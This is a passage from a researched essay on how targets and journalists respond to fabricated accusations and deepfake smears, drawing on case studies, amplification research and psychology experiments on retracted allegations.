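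The announcement of the arrest brought the story to a national audience, most of whom had never heard of the school. *An athletic director used AI to fake a high school principal's racist tirade* (Finley, 2024) shows how a headline can limit the damage. It puts the wrongdoer first and "fake" before the accusation, so someone who reads only the headline still learns that the principal was the victim. Check Your Fact's headline on Walz did not make clear that he was the victim.

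Prosecutors originally charged the athletic director with offences including theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025, he entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, and received a four-month jail sentence, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. The plea meant he accepted that prosecutors had the evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. The offence concerned the disruption to the school rather than the harm the fake did to the principal. The county's chief prosecutor had supported a change in state law, but it did not pass.

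Banerji (2024), in the trade newspaper Education Week, described the case as a warning to school staff about ruined reputations and costly investigations. The principal now runs another school in the county and has sued the school district, alleging that it should never have hired the athletic director. After the plea hearing, he said he was slowly rebuilding his career but that the experience "will never leave me" (FOP Lodge 4, *'Life will never be the same'*). By then, police, prosecutors and the press had all said he was innocent. He was better off than many people in his position because he could point to a named culprit and a court case.

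### Cara Hunter, Northern Ireland, 2022

In April 2022, Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly for the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), was less than three weeks from an election in which she was defending her seat. A stranger messaged her about a video on WhatsApp, a sexual clip of about forty seconds that people were sharing with the false claim that she was the woman in it.

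News reports conflict on how the clip was made. The Irish Times' *Online abuse* (2022) reported that it came from an existing film and that the woman's face was obscured. The message paired it with pictures of Hunter putting up election posters and a photograph from her private social media account. The Guardian's *'Cruel and malicious'* (2022) also described a clip from a film with a false claim attached. The BBC's *Creator of deepfake images of MLA yet to be found* (2025) reported that someone had digitally superimposed Hunter's face.

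Hunter herself told the Guardian in 2025 that the woman had seemed to have her face. She said she had found the original film, with the original woman's face, by running screenshots through reverse image searches. If the early reports are right, the forger may have used no AI, and the video would not count as a synthetic smear. Either way, Hunter had to decide whether to answer it.

Hunter considered a press release or a Facebook post, but her party advised against both. Party colleagues told her that her name would appear beside the word "pornography" and that people would go looking for the clip. They said that if 10,000 people knew about the video now, 100,000 would know once she drew attention to it. Hunter said the figures were "burnt into my brain."

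Nobody had measured either number. The sum also counts everyone who knows about the video as equally harmful to Hunter, even though the extra 90,000 would have learned of it from her own statement that it was false.

There was also evidence that people were already searching for the video. Hunter told the Irish Times that Twitter and Facebook both suggested a search for it when someone typed her name. Without a public statement from her, people who searched after hearing the rumour would have found nothing that contradicted it. The party could have written a short denial for canvassers and supporters to forward to the WhatsApp groups where they had seen the clip. Most of its readers would already have known about the video, so the denial would have done little to spread the claim.

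Hunter followed the advice, although she feared people would take her silence as proof. She campaigned while strangers sent her abuse and people she knew crossed the road to avoid her. She also had to explain the video to her father and her uncle in person. She reported the video to the police on 17 April, but they told her no crime had taken place. On 5 May she kept her seat by 14 votes.

The Guardian's 2025 article presents it as almost certain that the video lost her votes. That is likely, but nobody knows how many, and the narrow margin doesn't show that staying silent was a mistake. A press release that lost her 15 more votes than it won back would have lost her the seat, though one that won back more than it lost would have made the seat safer.

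Diane Forsythe, a Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) candidate, faced a similar smear in the same election. A Sunday newspaper phoned the DUP about a video that falsely claimed to show her. The paper didn't run the story, but the video spread widely in the last week of the campaign. The party's director of elections then said publicly that the material was false and "outrageously offensive", and that the party would take legal action against anyone who shared it. BBC's *NI election 2022* (2022) reported his statement without describing the material. Forsythe also won her seat, but she was still receiving messages about the video six weeks later.

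The two candidates offer the closest comparison among these incidents, but they stood in different constituencies for different parties, and the DUP spoke only after the video was already circulating widely. Both women won and continued to receive abuse. The DUP's statement evidently did not stop the video, but it gave voters a denial they could find before voting.

Hunter went public within days of the election, after consulting senior colleagues. An election statement had to persuade voters in a few days while competing with the rest of the campaign. Afterwards she could choose the interviewer and talk about the abuse itself, and she could no longer lose the seat over it. She told the Guardian in 2025 that going public had felt like an ethical duty because her position allowed her to help shape policy. That year she also appeared in a Channel 4 documentary in which a presenter made a deepfake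 of herself, according to Belfast Telegraph (2025).

In June 2022, after she had spoken out, Hunter searched for her own name and found a forum where people were still asking whether the video was real. The police have never identified its creator. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Assembly, shows that in August 2026, more than four years after the video appeared, Northern Ireland was still preparing offences covering sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. England and Wales had already made it an offence to create them.

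### What the four cases cannot establish

| Target | Reach at first response | First responder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Walz | Unknown; over four million views two days later | X users, on the first day | US officials blamed Russia after six days; Walz lost the election |
| Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová | Unknown; tens of thousands of listeners in all, by the lower estimate | Both targets, immediately | Šimečka's party came second |
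| Pikesville principal | Unknown; many people in the school community | The principal | Police called the recording fake after about three months; athletic director jailed |
| Cara Hunter | Thousands of WhatsApp shares | Hunter, publicly only after the vote | She won by 14 votes; creator never found |

The second column is mostly guesswork, although the choice between staying silent and responding depends on it. None of these people could find out how many others had seen the fake, and years later researchers still don't know.

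Walz and Šimečka lost and Hunter won, but those results don't show which response works better, just as the Texas result doesn't show what effect the Talarico video had. The cases also can't show that AI makes accusations more damaging, because the Walz video probably featured an actor and the Hunter clip may have been an ordinary film with a false caption.

These four incidents are on record because three of the fakes caused enough trouble to attract reporters and Hunter chose to talk about hers. The absence of fakes that were successfully ignored can be badly misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that forgers release a hundred fake videos and every target stays silent. Ninety-five of the videos die out within a day, and five reach a million people each. Reporters write about those five, so a researcher who collected the published cases would find that silence had failed every time, when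 it had worked 95 times out of 100.

The Walz material contains a hint of this. If no popular account had picked up the livestream of 5 October, few people outside a small circle would have heard its false claim. Clemson's researchers traced at least 52 false stories to Storm-1516 between August 2023 and early October 2024, but their list includes only the stories they noticed.

Hunter's silence would also have gone unnoticed if she had never broken it. The Guardian observed that almost no other public figures have spoken about sexual deepfakes of themselves, although many have probably been targets. Collections of cases would therefore leave out a candidate who ignored such a video, won easily and never mentioned it.

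Some of the worst outcomes are missing too. When a forgery is good enough that nobody exposes it, the accusation appears true in the public record, and the victim appears to be a guilty person who denied it. If the Pikesville police had never traced the recording, the principal might still appear guilty.

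## What journalists report, and the arguments for silence and for speaking

Editors often have to decide within hours whether to report a fake. *The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018), an influential report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how they decide. Whitney Phillips, who had studied internet trolls since 2008, interviewed 50 people: staff writers, editors and freelancers at outlets such as the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *Slate*, and some journalism professors, ethicists and media watchdogs. She left out the right-leaning press because she thought mainstream outlets had the most power to amplify.

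She studied coverage of far-right activists, hoaxes and harassment around the 2016 US election, so her findings apply to fabricated accusations only by analogy. Every reporter she interviewed acknowledged that publicising damaging falsehoods has consequences. Most were deeply concerned about this, and just as many were deeply concerned about not publicising the falsehoods.

### What the journalists said, and Phillips's tests

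Adi Robertson of *The Verge*, a technology site, said even a sympathetic story "paints a target on people's back", and that the risk grows when someone is already being harassed. Abby Ohlheiser of the *Washington Post* thought reliable coverage encourages hoaxers to repeat the same tricks. A BuzzFeed reporter believed debunking a story before it has spread "does even more damage", because it implies the claim deserves a response.

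Emanuel Maiberg of *Motherboard* thought that Gamergate, a harassment campaign that began in 2014 and targeted women in the games industry, became much worse because the press stayed away. "Nobody in videogames planted a flag," he said. Another writer volunteered for difficult stories so that a less experienced colleague wouldn't get them and make mistakes.

Many reporters also had less choice about what to cover than people in this debate assume. Some told Phillips that they regretted covering hoaxes but had been assigned the story by an editor. One editor explained that quick write-ups of whatever is getting attention online are tempting because they cost little and bring in traffic, which helps pay for better journalism. Advice on amplification therefore has to persuade the people who assign stories and write headlines, as well as reporters.

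Phillips suggests that editors ask whether a story has passed its tipping point, whether coverage would do some social good, and whether it could cause harm, such as professional damage to someone or an attack on a source. Laura Norkin, a former editor at *Refinery29*, framed the first test as whether the story would "just go away" if nobody covered it.

For outright falsehoods, a science and technology writer gave Phillips four further questions:

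- Has the falsehood reached the tipping point?
- Would readers learn something useful from a debunk?
- Is there something they could do about it?
- Is dislodging the falsehood in some places worth the risk of entrenching it in others?

If every answer is no, the story isn't worth reporting yet. Read literally, this lets a newsroom publish on a single yes, so a debunk with a good lesson about spotting deepfakes could appear when only 300 people had seen the video. That would be unfair to someone falsely accused of a crime, who would be harmed so that readers could learn the lesson. Phillips's harm test should rule this out, but she doesn't say how to weigh harm to one person against a benefit to many.

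Her tests also depend on judgement, so two careful editors could apply them to the same video and disagree. CJR's *How can journalists stop providing oxygen to trolls and extremists?* (2018) asks what counts as harm, and whether a story has reached the tipping point once an obscure blog or a couple of niche sites have written about it.

### The tipping point and the Breakout Scale

Phillips took the idea of the tipping point from Claire Wardle, a co-founder of First Draft, an organisation that advised journalists on online falsehoods. Kwan, in her guide for First Draft, illustrates it with a "Trumpet of Amplification". A false story may start on an anonymous message board, pass through private messages and niche communities, and reach the biggest social networks, where journalists pick it up. Kwan looks for a claim that jumps from one platform to another or moves very fast on one. She also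 warns that if journalists wait too long, a falsehood may already have spread beyond control.

The American Press Institute points out in its advice to journalists that the right moment to report a fabrication differs between newsrooms, because their audiences differ in size, location and makeup. It describes how the *Washington Post* decided to report the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi. The video already had more than a million views, but the editors also considered the growing tension between Pelosi and President Trump, and that YouTube had removed the video while Facebook had refused to.

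The tipping point is a useful test for claims that start on the fringe and might reach the general public. It works badly for the fake recording of the Pikesville principal, which did most of its early damage among people connected with the school. An editor who waited for the recording to spread beyond that community would have acted only after the threats. A local newspaper could have reported his denial with little risk of spreading the recording further, because many of its readers already knew about it.

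Ben Nimmo, a former director of investigations at Graphika, designed a more detailed measure called the Breakout Scale. He first published it in 2020, and his later account appears in a Carnegie Endowment collection with an introduction by Jackson and Smith (2022). Investigators using the scale ask how many communities have been exposed to an operation's content and how many platforms it is on, counting newspapers and celebrities as platforms.

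| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 sites, mostly unnoticed |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
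| Four | Mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | A direct effect on events or policy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that a disinformation network had run |

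Nimmo suggests that investigators may do better to keep watching an operation in Category One or Two until they are confident who is behind it. He would tell the platforms about a Category Three operation but not immediately tell the public, to avoid pushing the operation into Category Four. Operations in Categories Five and Six are more likely to need immediate exposure.

The Talarico video is hard to place on this scale. It was in Category One when bots first shared it on X. When a popular right-wing account picked it up, it arguably reached Category Two, because it was still on one platform. But Nimmo counts any influencer with a major following as a celebrity, so it may have gone straight to Category Five. An investigator who placed it in Category Two might keep watching, while one who placed it in Category Five would probably expose it at once.

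It is also unclear whether a debunk counts as a breakout. Nimmo defines Category Four as uncritical reporting by mainstream media, but he also says what matters is whether a report brings the claims to new audiences, which a critical report can also do. AP's article on the Talarico and Brown videos was critical from its first sentence, but it still told many people that the videos existed.

Nimmo says the scale measures potential impact, and that measuring actual impact would require later analysis of much more data. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. An editor on deadline can't make that comparison, so the scale is still useful for deciding which operation to look at first.

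The scale is less useful for smears that need only a small audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, similarly argues that it suits operations that seek to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. A fake recording sent to one employer might stay in Category One until the target lost their job.

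### From strategic silence to strategic amplification

Strategic silence works only if editors can keep a claim from the public by not reporting it. In a 2019 article, *Stop the Presses?*, Joan Donovan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, argued that the information landscape had "destabilized the notion" that editors could use silence strategically, according to the American Press Institute. They proposed strategic amplification instead, which means choosing what to publicise, and in what form, based on its likely effect on the public.

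This gives editors more options than publishing or staying silent. In the Talarico case, a newspaper could have reported the former pupil's denial and the forger's method without describing the accusation. Donovan and boyd also extend the responsibility to technology companies, whose algorithms can amplify a smear by recommending it, even if every newspaper ignores it.

Strategic amplification still allows for silence. The American Press Institute says that journalists have to cover false claims about vaccines for the sake of public health, but that an editor might reasonably ignore a local meeting of anti-vaccine campaigners. However, strategic amplification is compatible with almost any careful decision, so it gives editors little help when they disagree.

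Phillips has expressed doubts herself, saying in CJR's *Journalists have to walk a fine line, says disinformation expert Whitney Phillips* (2019) that publicity sometimes disinfects, like sunlight, and sometimes works like a "hydroponic grow light". Journalists can't know in advance what the long-term effect will be.

Phillips's later essay, *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (2024), notes that millions of people now get their information from platforms such as TikTok, so newspapers' decisions shape public debate less than they did when she wrote her report. This weakens the arguments for both silence and speaking, because a newspaper's silence does less to contain a smear and its debunk probably reaches fewer of the people who saw the smear.

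She also thinks that some outlets learned the lesson about amplification "a little too well". They stopped routinely reporting Donald Trump's most outrageous claims, which still circulated in right-wing networks, while many other people became less aware of what he was saying. This is a good argument for reporting on powerful people who spread falsehoods, but a weaker one for reporting a smear by an anonymous account, because readers lose little by never hearing about a made-up accusation of a crime. When a former president of Slovakia's Supreme Court shared the fake recording, that was arguably newsworthy, but a journalist could have reported it without including a transcript.

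Phillips also regrets the word "disinformation", which many conservatives take as a sign that the speaker is a liberal who looks down on them. PolitiFact's headline on the Talarico video blamed a Russian disinformation group, which may have put off some of the people most likely to believe the video. A headline such as "The man in this video is not the former pupil" would give readers a fact they can check without using that word.

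### Newsrooms and journalists facing deepfakes

Phillips did her interviews before convincing deepfakes were easy to make. *The impacts of deepfakes on journalism* (Raemy and Puppis, 2025) reports interviews with ten people at major Swiss news organisations, including heads of investigation and fact-checking and a product manager for AI. Journalists mostly saw deepfakes as a form of disinformation and had trouble imagining good uses for the technology in their work.

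The researchers concluded that newsrooms need technical expertise but also a return to professional norms and more awareness among journalists and audiences. The study interviewed only ten people in one country, and interviews capture opinions better than behaviour. Still, the emphasis on norms is sensible, because a detector can help an editor judge whether a video is fake but not whether to report it.

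Reporters Without Borders' *Dealing with Deepfakes* (2026) begins its advice to targeted journalists by telling them to warn the public. It also recommends checking whether a deepfake is a sponsored post, because the payment can be traced. Meta and Google both have public advertising libraries where a target can check.

The advice to warn the public applies however few people have seen the fake. That makes sense for investment scams that use journalists' faces, because people who hear the warning before they see the advertisement may avoid losing money. Someone who first hears of a false accusation through the target's denial gets no comparable benefit. Journalists should therefore be slower to publicize a false criminal accusation against them than an investment scam that uses their faces.

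Reporters Without Borders' *Responding to Deepfakes* (2026) advises news organisations to prepare for attacks by monitoring platforms for their journalists' names, compiling a list of contacts at the platforms, and training their lawyers in the relevant laws. Monitoring is particularly useful because it can reveal a smear before many people have seen it.

The organisation also wants newsrooms to mark their genuine content with metadata or invisible watermarks, because many deepfakes imitate news programmes. This could help a platform or fact-checker confirm that a clip like the Sherrod Brown newscast is fake, but most viewers would not notice that an invisible mark was missing.

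### Working rules for headlines, links, screenshots and embedding

Once a newsroom decides to report a fabricated accusation, it can still limit the harm. These rules combine advice from Kwan and Phillips, adapted to accusations:

- Lead the headline with what is true or what the forger did, and keep the target's name away from the charge.
- Avoid ordinary links to the fake. If readers need one, use a no-follow link, which tells search engines to ignore it when ranking pages.
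- Use a screenshot only if a written description won't do, and print the warning across the image itself.
- Don't embed the original post. Use a short clip or a still, with a label on it.
- Don't reply to the fake or repost it from an account with many followers.
- Leave out social media handles, workplaces and home towns of private people whom the forger accused or impersonated.

Advice on headlines partly conflicts. Kwan would avoid the words "fake" and "false", because calling something false can strengthen the idea, and people need another explanation to replace it. She prefers words that describe the manipulation, such as "slowed down". The American Press Institute praises the *Washington Post* for making "faked" the first word of its Pelosi headline, partly because search engines may show only the beginning of a headline. For a fabricated witness, "Impostor posed as candidate's former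 pupil" would satisfy both, since it opens with the deception and describes what happened.

Some editors use a "truth sandwich", a term from a 2018 conversation between the linguist George Lakoff and the CNN presenter Brian Stelter. The writer states the truth, then the falsehood, then the truth again. This is hard to do with an invented crime, because the truth is that nothing happened. The American Press Institute notes this difficulty with Trump's claim that Barack Obama had begged for a meeting with Kim Jong Un, which reporters could rebut only by quoting denials from former officials. An article about a fake witness can start with something that did happen, such as the real person saying that he isn't the man in the video.

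Journalists can draw attention to a site whether or not they link to it. In 2019, a *New York Times* reporter covering a parody of Joe Biden's presidential campaign site did not link to the parody, to avoid raising its search ranking, but included screenshots and wrote out the address. The next day, Google searches for the site jumped higher than they had during earlier coverage. A no-follow link would have protected the ranking but still sent readers to the site. The case for any link to a fabricated accusation is weaker, because few readers need to watch a fake to understand that it is fake.

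Labels should be part of the image because people can copy an image without its caption. In the early 1990s, the communications scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson similarly advised television networks to show a misleading political advertisement inside a graphic, such as a television set, so that viewers didn't mistake it for news footage.

An embedded post also sends readers to the account that published it, and that account may be fake. The *Los Angeles Times* reporter used the tweets as examples of public anger at Starbucks over its plan to hire refugees, but the accounts belonged to Russian trolls.

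Lead Stories broke the rule on private people's details in its report on Talarico. Phillips warned in 2018 that victims' social media profiles can become "roadmaps" for further abuse.

### A break-even calculation

The choice between silence and speaking can be written as a simple comparison. The numbers that follow are invented, for illustration only.

Let E be the number of people who will meet the fake anyway, including those who have already seen it. The response reaches a share r of them and lowers the proportion who believe the accusation by d. Let U be the number of people who hear of the charge only through the response, and h the share of them who come to think worse of the target. Responding helps when:

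E × r × d > U × h

The left side is the number of people who stop believing the accusation, and the right side is the number who start to suspect the target. Suppose the response reaches a fifth of the E people who met the fake (r = 0.2) and lowers belief among them by 20 percentage points (d = 0.2), so that 4% of E stop believing it. If the response also reaches 500,000 new people and one in a hundred starts to suspect the target, that is 5,000 people. E must then be more than 125,000 for the response to do more good than harm.

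| Version of the response | U | h | E must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National report | 500,000 | 0.01 | 125,000 |
| Same reach, better wording | 500,000 | 0.002 | 25,000 |
| Reply that reaches fewer new people | 50,000 | 0.01 | 12,500 |
| Fewer new people and better wording | 50,000 | 0.002 | 2,500 |

The threshold falls fiftyfold between the first row and the last, so how the target answers can matter more than whether they answer. A platform's label on the video adds almost nobody to U, so it is worth having at nearly any value of E. Even a carefully worded report has a high threshold if its audience is very large. With five million new readers and h at 0.002, E would have to exceed 250,000.

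If the guesses of Cara Hunter's party colleagues were right, E was 10,000 and U was 90,000. With the other values from the first row, a press release would have cleared her name with 400 people and damaged it with 900, so their advice to stay silent was sound. With better wording, the second number would have fallen to 180, and she should have spoken. E would have been higher if the video was going to keep spreading, as rumours on WhatsApp often do.

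Nobody knows E, r or U on the day, but an editor can estimate them roughly. Later sections cover experiments that supply values for d and h.

The calculation also leaves out several things. People who see a response may share it or go looking for the fake, and either would change E. A published denial fills a data void, so it can help someone who searches the target's name months later. The formula gives everyone equal weight, although an employer's opinion may matter more to the target than the opinions of a thousand strangers.

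The result also doesn't account for the target's dignity or legal position, either of which can be a good reason to ignore it. Someone falsely accused of a serious crime may reasonably want to deny it publicly, even if a few more people end up suspecting them. A lawyer may want a prompt denial on record or may advise saying nothing during an investigation.

### Objections to silence

Silence works best if no outlet reports the smear. Phillips's interviewees worried that another reporter would get to a story first and cover it badly, and some said that outlets often report a story just because others have. If ten newsrooms hear of a smear and each independently has a 90% chance of ignoring it, the chance that all ten ignore it is about 35%. Popular accounts can also spread a smear without any newsroom's help, as a QAnon account did with the Walz video.

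This objection is strongest after a rival has published. E is then larger and U is smaller, because many people have already heard the claim, so a careful correction is more likely to help. Before that, the possibility that someone else will publish is a reason to prepare a correction, but not necessarily to publish first. Newsrooms can also agree to speak together. In *The current threat online is not false content but misleading posts*, an article on Journalism.co.uk, Wardle urges journalists to amplify debunks collectively, to give them weight. But she complains that "nobody reads the 800 word fact-check" and that people see several outlets repeat the lie, so joint action helps only if the headlines are good.

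Editors also can't see private channels. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, a data analyst in Brazil, explains the problem in the same collection as Nimmo. If each of the 256 members of a full WhatsApp group forwarded a message to a different full group, it could reach about 65,500 people in one round and 16.7 million in the next. Real messages spread far less, because groups overlap and most people forward nothing. But every recipient gets a separate copy, which survives if a platform deletes the original post, and nobody outside the groups can count the copies.

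A newsroom that sees 200 views on X may therefore be seeing only a small part of the audience. It can look for indirect signs of wider spread, such as readers writing in to ask about the claim, or search engines suggesting it next to the target's name. If the signs are unclear, the target can give a short denial only to people who ask, which adds little to U.

Silence can also look like a cover-up. Felix Simon, a freelance reporter for German-language newspapers, told Phillips that the German press faced this problem with the far-right party AfD, whose supporters already called journalists liars. The press was accused of bias for critical reports and of failing to report the news when it ignored the party. A newspaper that says nothing about a fake video of a politician it has endorsed would be in a similar position.

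But only people who know about the accusation can suspect a cover-up, so this objection is another reason to answer those who have seen the fake, though not to tell everyone else. An editor can reply to readers who complain, or publish a general policy on unverified accusations, without naming the target.

Wardle, quoted by Kwan, says hoaxers count a debunk by an influential news organisation as a win, because "it all amounts to coverage". In February 2018, users of the message board 4chan planted false links between the gunman in the Parkland school shooting and white supremacist groups, knowing reporters would come looking. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, reported the connection as real, and news outlets repeated the claim.

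The operators of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, sent fakes to newsrooms and fact-checking organisations and asked them to verify the material. Each request takes up a fact-checker's time, and each published debunk introduces the fake to that organisation's readers. The requests can also mislead fact-checkers about how far a claim has spread, since ten emails about a video may look like public concern even if one person sent them all.

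Fact-checkers can't reliably decide whether to publish a debunk by considering what the forgers want, because a debunk that reaches mostly people who believed the fake can hurt the forgers even if they hoped for it. Fact-checkers should still discount unsolicited requests to check a fake as evidence of its spread, and look for independent signs that real people have seen it. If they find none, they can describe the campaign's methods without repeating each accusation, and pass the fakes to the platforms.

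They should also keep records of what they find. Analysts had catalogued the unusual features of Secondary Infektion while it was still in Category Two and almost nobody was paying attention. According to Nimmo, that work made it possible to expose the operation after Corbyn unveiled its leaked documents in 2019.

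## Experiments on written accusations that are later withdrawn

For decades, psychologists have given people false claims, retracted them and measured how much influence the claims still had. Most of these experiments use short written stories about invented people and events. The results are relevant to two values in the break-even calculation: how much a correction lowers belief among people who have seen the claim, and how much it harms the target among people who haven't.

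### The warehouse fire

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual design. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. An early statement contains a false detail and a later one corrects it. Participants then answer open-ended questions about what they remember and about why things happened.

The best-known story used in these experiments is about a warehouse fire. Participants read that someone had carelessly stored flammable chemicals in the building, and later that there were no such chemicals. A researcher might then ask why the fire spread so quickly. The question doesn't mention chemicals, so anyone who brings them up is still relying on the withdrawn detail. Researchers measure the continued influence effect by comparing these participants' answers with those of a group that never read about chemicals.

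People can show the effect even when they remember the correction. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) note in *Displacing misinformation about events* that the same person may correctly answer that the warehouse held no chemicals and then say that chemicals caused the fire.

One explanation, which Spearing and colleagues suggested for their car crash study, is that the false detail fills a gap in the story. Without the chemicals, people no longer know what started the fire, so they keep them in their explanation. The main evidence is that the effect shrinks or disappears when the correction gives another cause, such as arson.

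The other explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. A question about the fire brings the chemicals to mind automatically, but remembering that the claim about them was withdrawn takes effort. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues found in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2022) that people who forgot a correction tended to drift back towards the false belief. A correction should include what really happened if the gap matters most, or be memorable and repeated if retrieval does.

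Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, generally find that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. They describe the effect of false information as typically very large on beliefs and considerably smaller on attitudes. Such averages combine stories about fires and vaccines with stories about people, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a person's reputation.

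### What happens when the story accuses a person

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, tested whether a withdrawn allegation still affects how people judge the accused. Participants read about the mostly mundane behaviour of a fictional university student. Some also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of those later read a retraction. The withdrawn allegation affected neither their ratings of his character nor their predictions of how he would behave, even when his name suggested a background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. There was a hint of lasting damage only in ratings of his face.

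Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) had reached the opposite conclusion from three experiments on political information. One allegation was that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. Participants' opinion of the candidate stayed lower even when the allegation was corrected immediately. Thorson calls this a belief echo, in which a person stops believing the claim but keeps the dislike it produced.

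Thorson's dissertation *Belief Echoes* (2013), on which the article is based, distinguishes two ways this can happen. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises because the accusation has more force than the correction. In a cognitive echo, the person accepts that the accusation was false but reasons that other accusations are now more likely to be true.

Nyhan and Reifler's experiment shows that an accusation can keep much of its effect on readers even after a good denial. In October 2012 the polling firm YouGov showed 1,000 Americans news items about a fictional state senator who had suddenly resigned. A control group read only about the resignation. A second group also read that he faced a bribery investigation. A third group read all of that plus his denial and a letter from prosecutors stating that he wasn't under investigation. A fourth group read everything the third did and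 then learned that he was leaving to become president of a university.

The researchers asked how likely it was that he had taken bribes or broken the law, on a scale from 1 to 5. The innuendo raised the average by 0.78 points above the control group. With the denial and the letter, the average was still 0.55 points higher, so strong evidence removed less than a third of the increase. With the new job added, it was only about 0.06 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. His general popularity followed the same pattern, although the prestigious new job might have raised that anyway.

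Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, used a format closer to social media. They wrote mock posts about 27 fictional candidates and based the accusations on false claims about real politicians. Each participant saw nine candidates who were accused in a post and then cleared by a news organisation, nine who were accused and never cleared, and nine who were not accused. The refutations were thorough, and each explained how a misunderstanding or a deliberate lie had led to the false story.

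Participants still rated the cleared candidates below those who had never faced an accusation. The gap was about half a standard deviation immediately and about a quarter after two days. Every participant rated both kinds of candidate, so if the differences followed a bell curve, about seven in ten rated the cleared candidates lower at first, and about six in ten did so two days later. With no effect, five in ten would have done so.

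The effect also remained when the researchers looked only at candidates whose posts, including the refutation, participants had recognised correctly, which suggests that forgetting is not the whole explanation. The damage was greater among younger people, people who trusted their intuition and people who knew less about how digital media work. Republicans and Democrats did not differ.

### Why some reputations recover and others don't

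The way researchers measure impressions might explain the conflict. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues found no lasting damage in four earlier experiments, in which participants repeatedly rated a fictional man called John as they read about him. But repeated rating may draw attention to the latest item, which favours the retraction. So for *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), they ran three more experiments, each with about 300 people, who judged John only at the end.

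The three experiments used written accusations that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head or cut down his neighbours' tree, and a later statement withdrew the accusation. Only the accusation about the dog did lasting damage to John's reputation, so having readers judge him at the end can't be enough to cause such damage.

Thorson's distinction between what people believe and whom they like doesn't fully explain the results either. It predicts that belief recovers and liking doesn't, but in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment both stayed damaged after the denial. In Mickelberg and colleagues' experiments, both were damaged in the case of the dog and recovered in the other two cases.

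Indirect measures may still detect an effect that direct questions miss, as the ratings of the student's face did. *Can we undo our first impressions*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes experiments in which photographs still triggered the old reaction after people had explicitly dropped the belief. But even gut reactions can change quickly if the new evidence is believable and reveals something about the person's character, according to *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People*.

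The seriousness of the charge explains little by itself, since people in pilot ratings judged John's three offences almost equally immoral. Before the retraction, the dog story made him less likeable than the other two did, so an accusation of cruelty may be harder to undo than one of dishonesty. But slapping a girlfriend is also cruel, and direct ratings of the student accused of that recovered fully.

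There is better support for the role of another culprit or explanation. With one, the fictional senator recovered almost completely; without one, he recovered only partially. But this can't account for everything. Mickelberg and colleagues deliberately left two facts in John's story that still needed explaining after the retraction cleared him: the dog had a head injury and the neighbours' tree was gone. Suspicion lingered only over the dog's injury.

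What the alternative explains also matters. Nyhan and Reifler explained an event, the resignation, while Cohen and colleagues explained where the accusation came from, and the candidates' ratings stayed lower. Someone accused of an invented crime can explain only where the accusation came from.

The type of target also seems to matter. The clearest lasting effects concern politicians, whom many people already distrust, while John and the student were strangers to participants. Accounts of the role of party differ. Mickelberg and colleagues describe Thorson's effect as limited to politicians from the opposing party, whereas Thorson's dissertation reports affective echoes across party lines and cognitive echoes mainly when the charge fit a person's politics. Cohen and colleagues found damage even with almost no party cues.

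Sample size may be the best explanation for the differing results. In the dog experiment, about a fifth of the harm to John's likeability survived the retraction. About a fifth also survived in the affair experiment, but the harm was smaller to begin with, and with around 100 people in each group the researchers couldn't distinguish the remainder from chance. Pooling the three experiments gave a small average loss of likeability, 0.13, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.09. Those results fit a small real effect that studies of this size often miss.

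A small effect on strangers' ratings could still be large for someone whose livelihood depends on trust. But people's opinions of famous candidates are hard to change in either direction. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran experiments in eight panels of between 1,599 and 2,582 people during the 2020 US election. Fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but had minuscule effects on attitudes. By contrast, people have no prior opinion of a fictional state senator, and neither do most people who hear a fake recording of a school principal they don't know.

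### Questions and denials that do the damage themselves

In all the accusation experiments above, participants saw the charge before its correction, but some people first learn of a charge from a denial. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that headlines could make readers think worse of a person merely by asking about a charge or denying one.

Kapferer's chapter on rumours reports similar findings from research on innuendo. Innuendo persuaded people less than a direct accusation did, but it left a negative impression even when the source had little credibility.

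Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) suggest in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that this happens because listeners know people don't usually ask pointed questions without a reason, so they infer that the questioner has some evidence. A denial invites a similar inference, since few people deny a crime unless somebody thinks they committed it.

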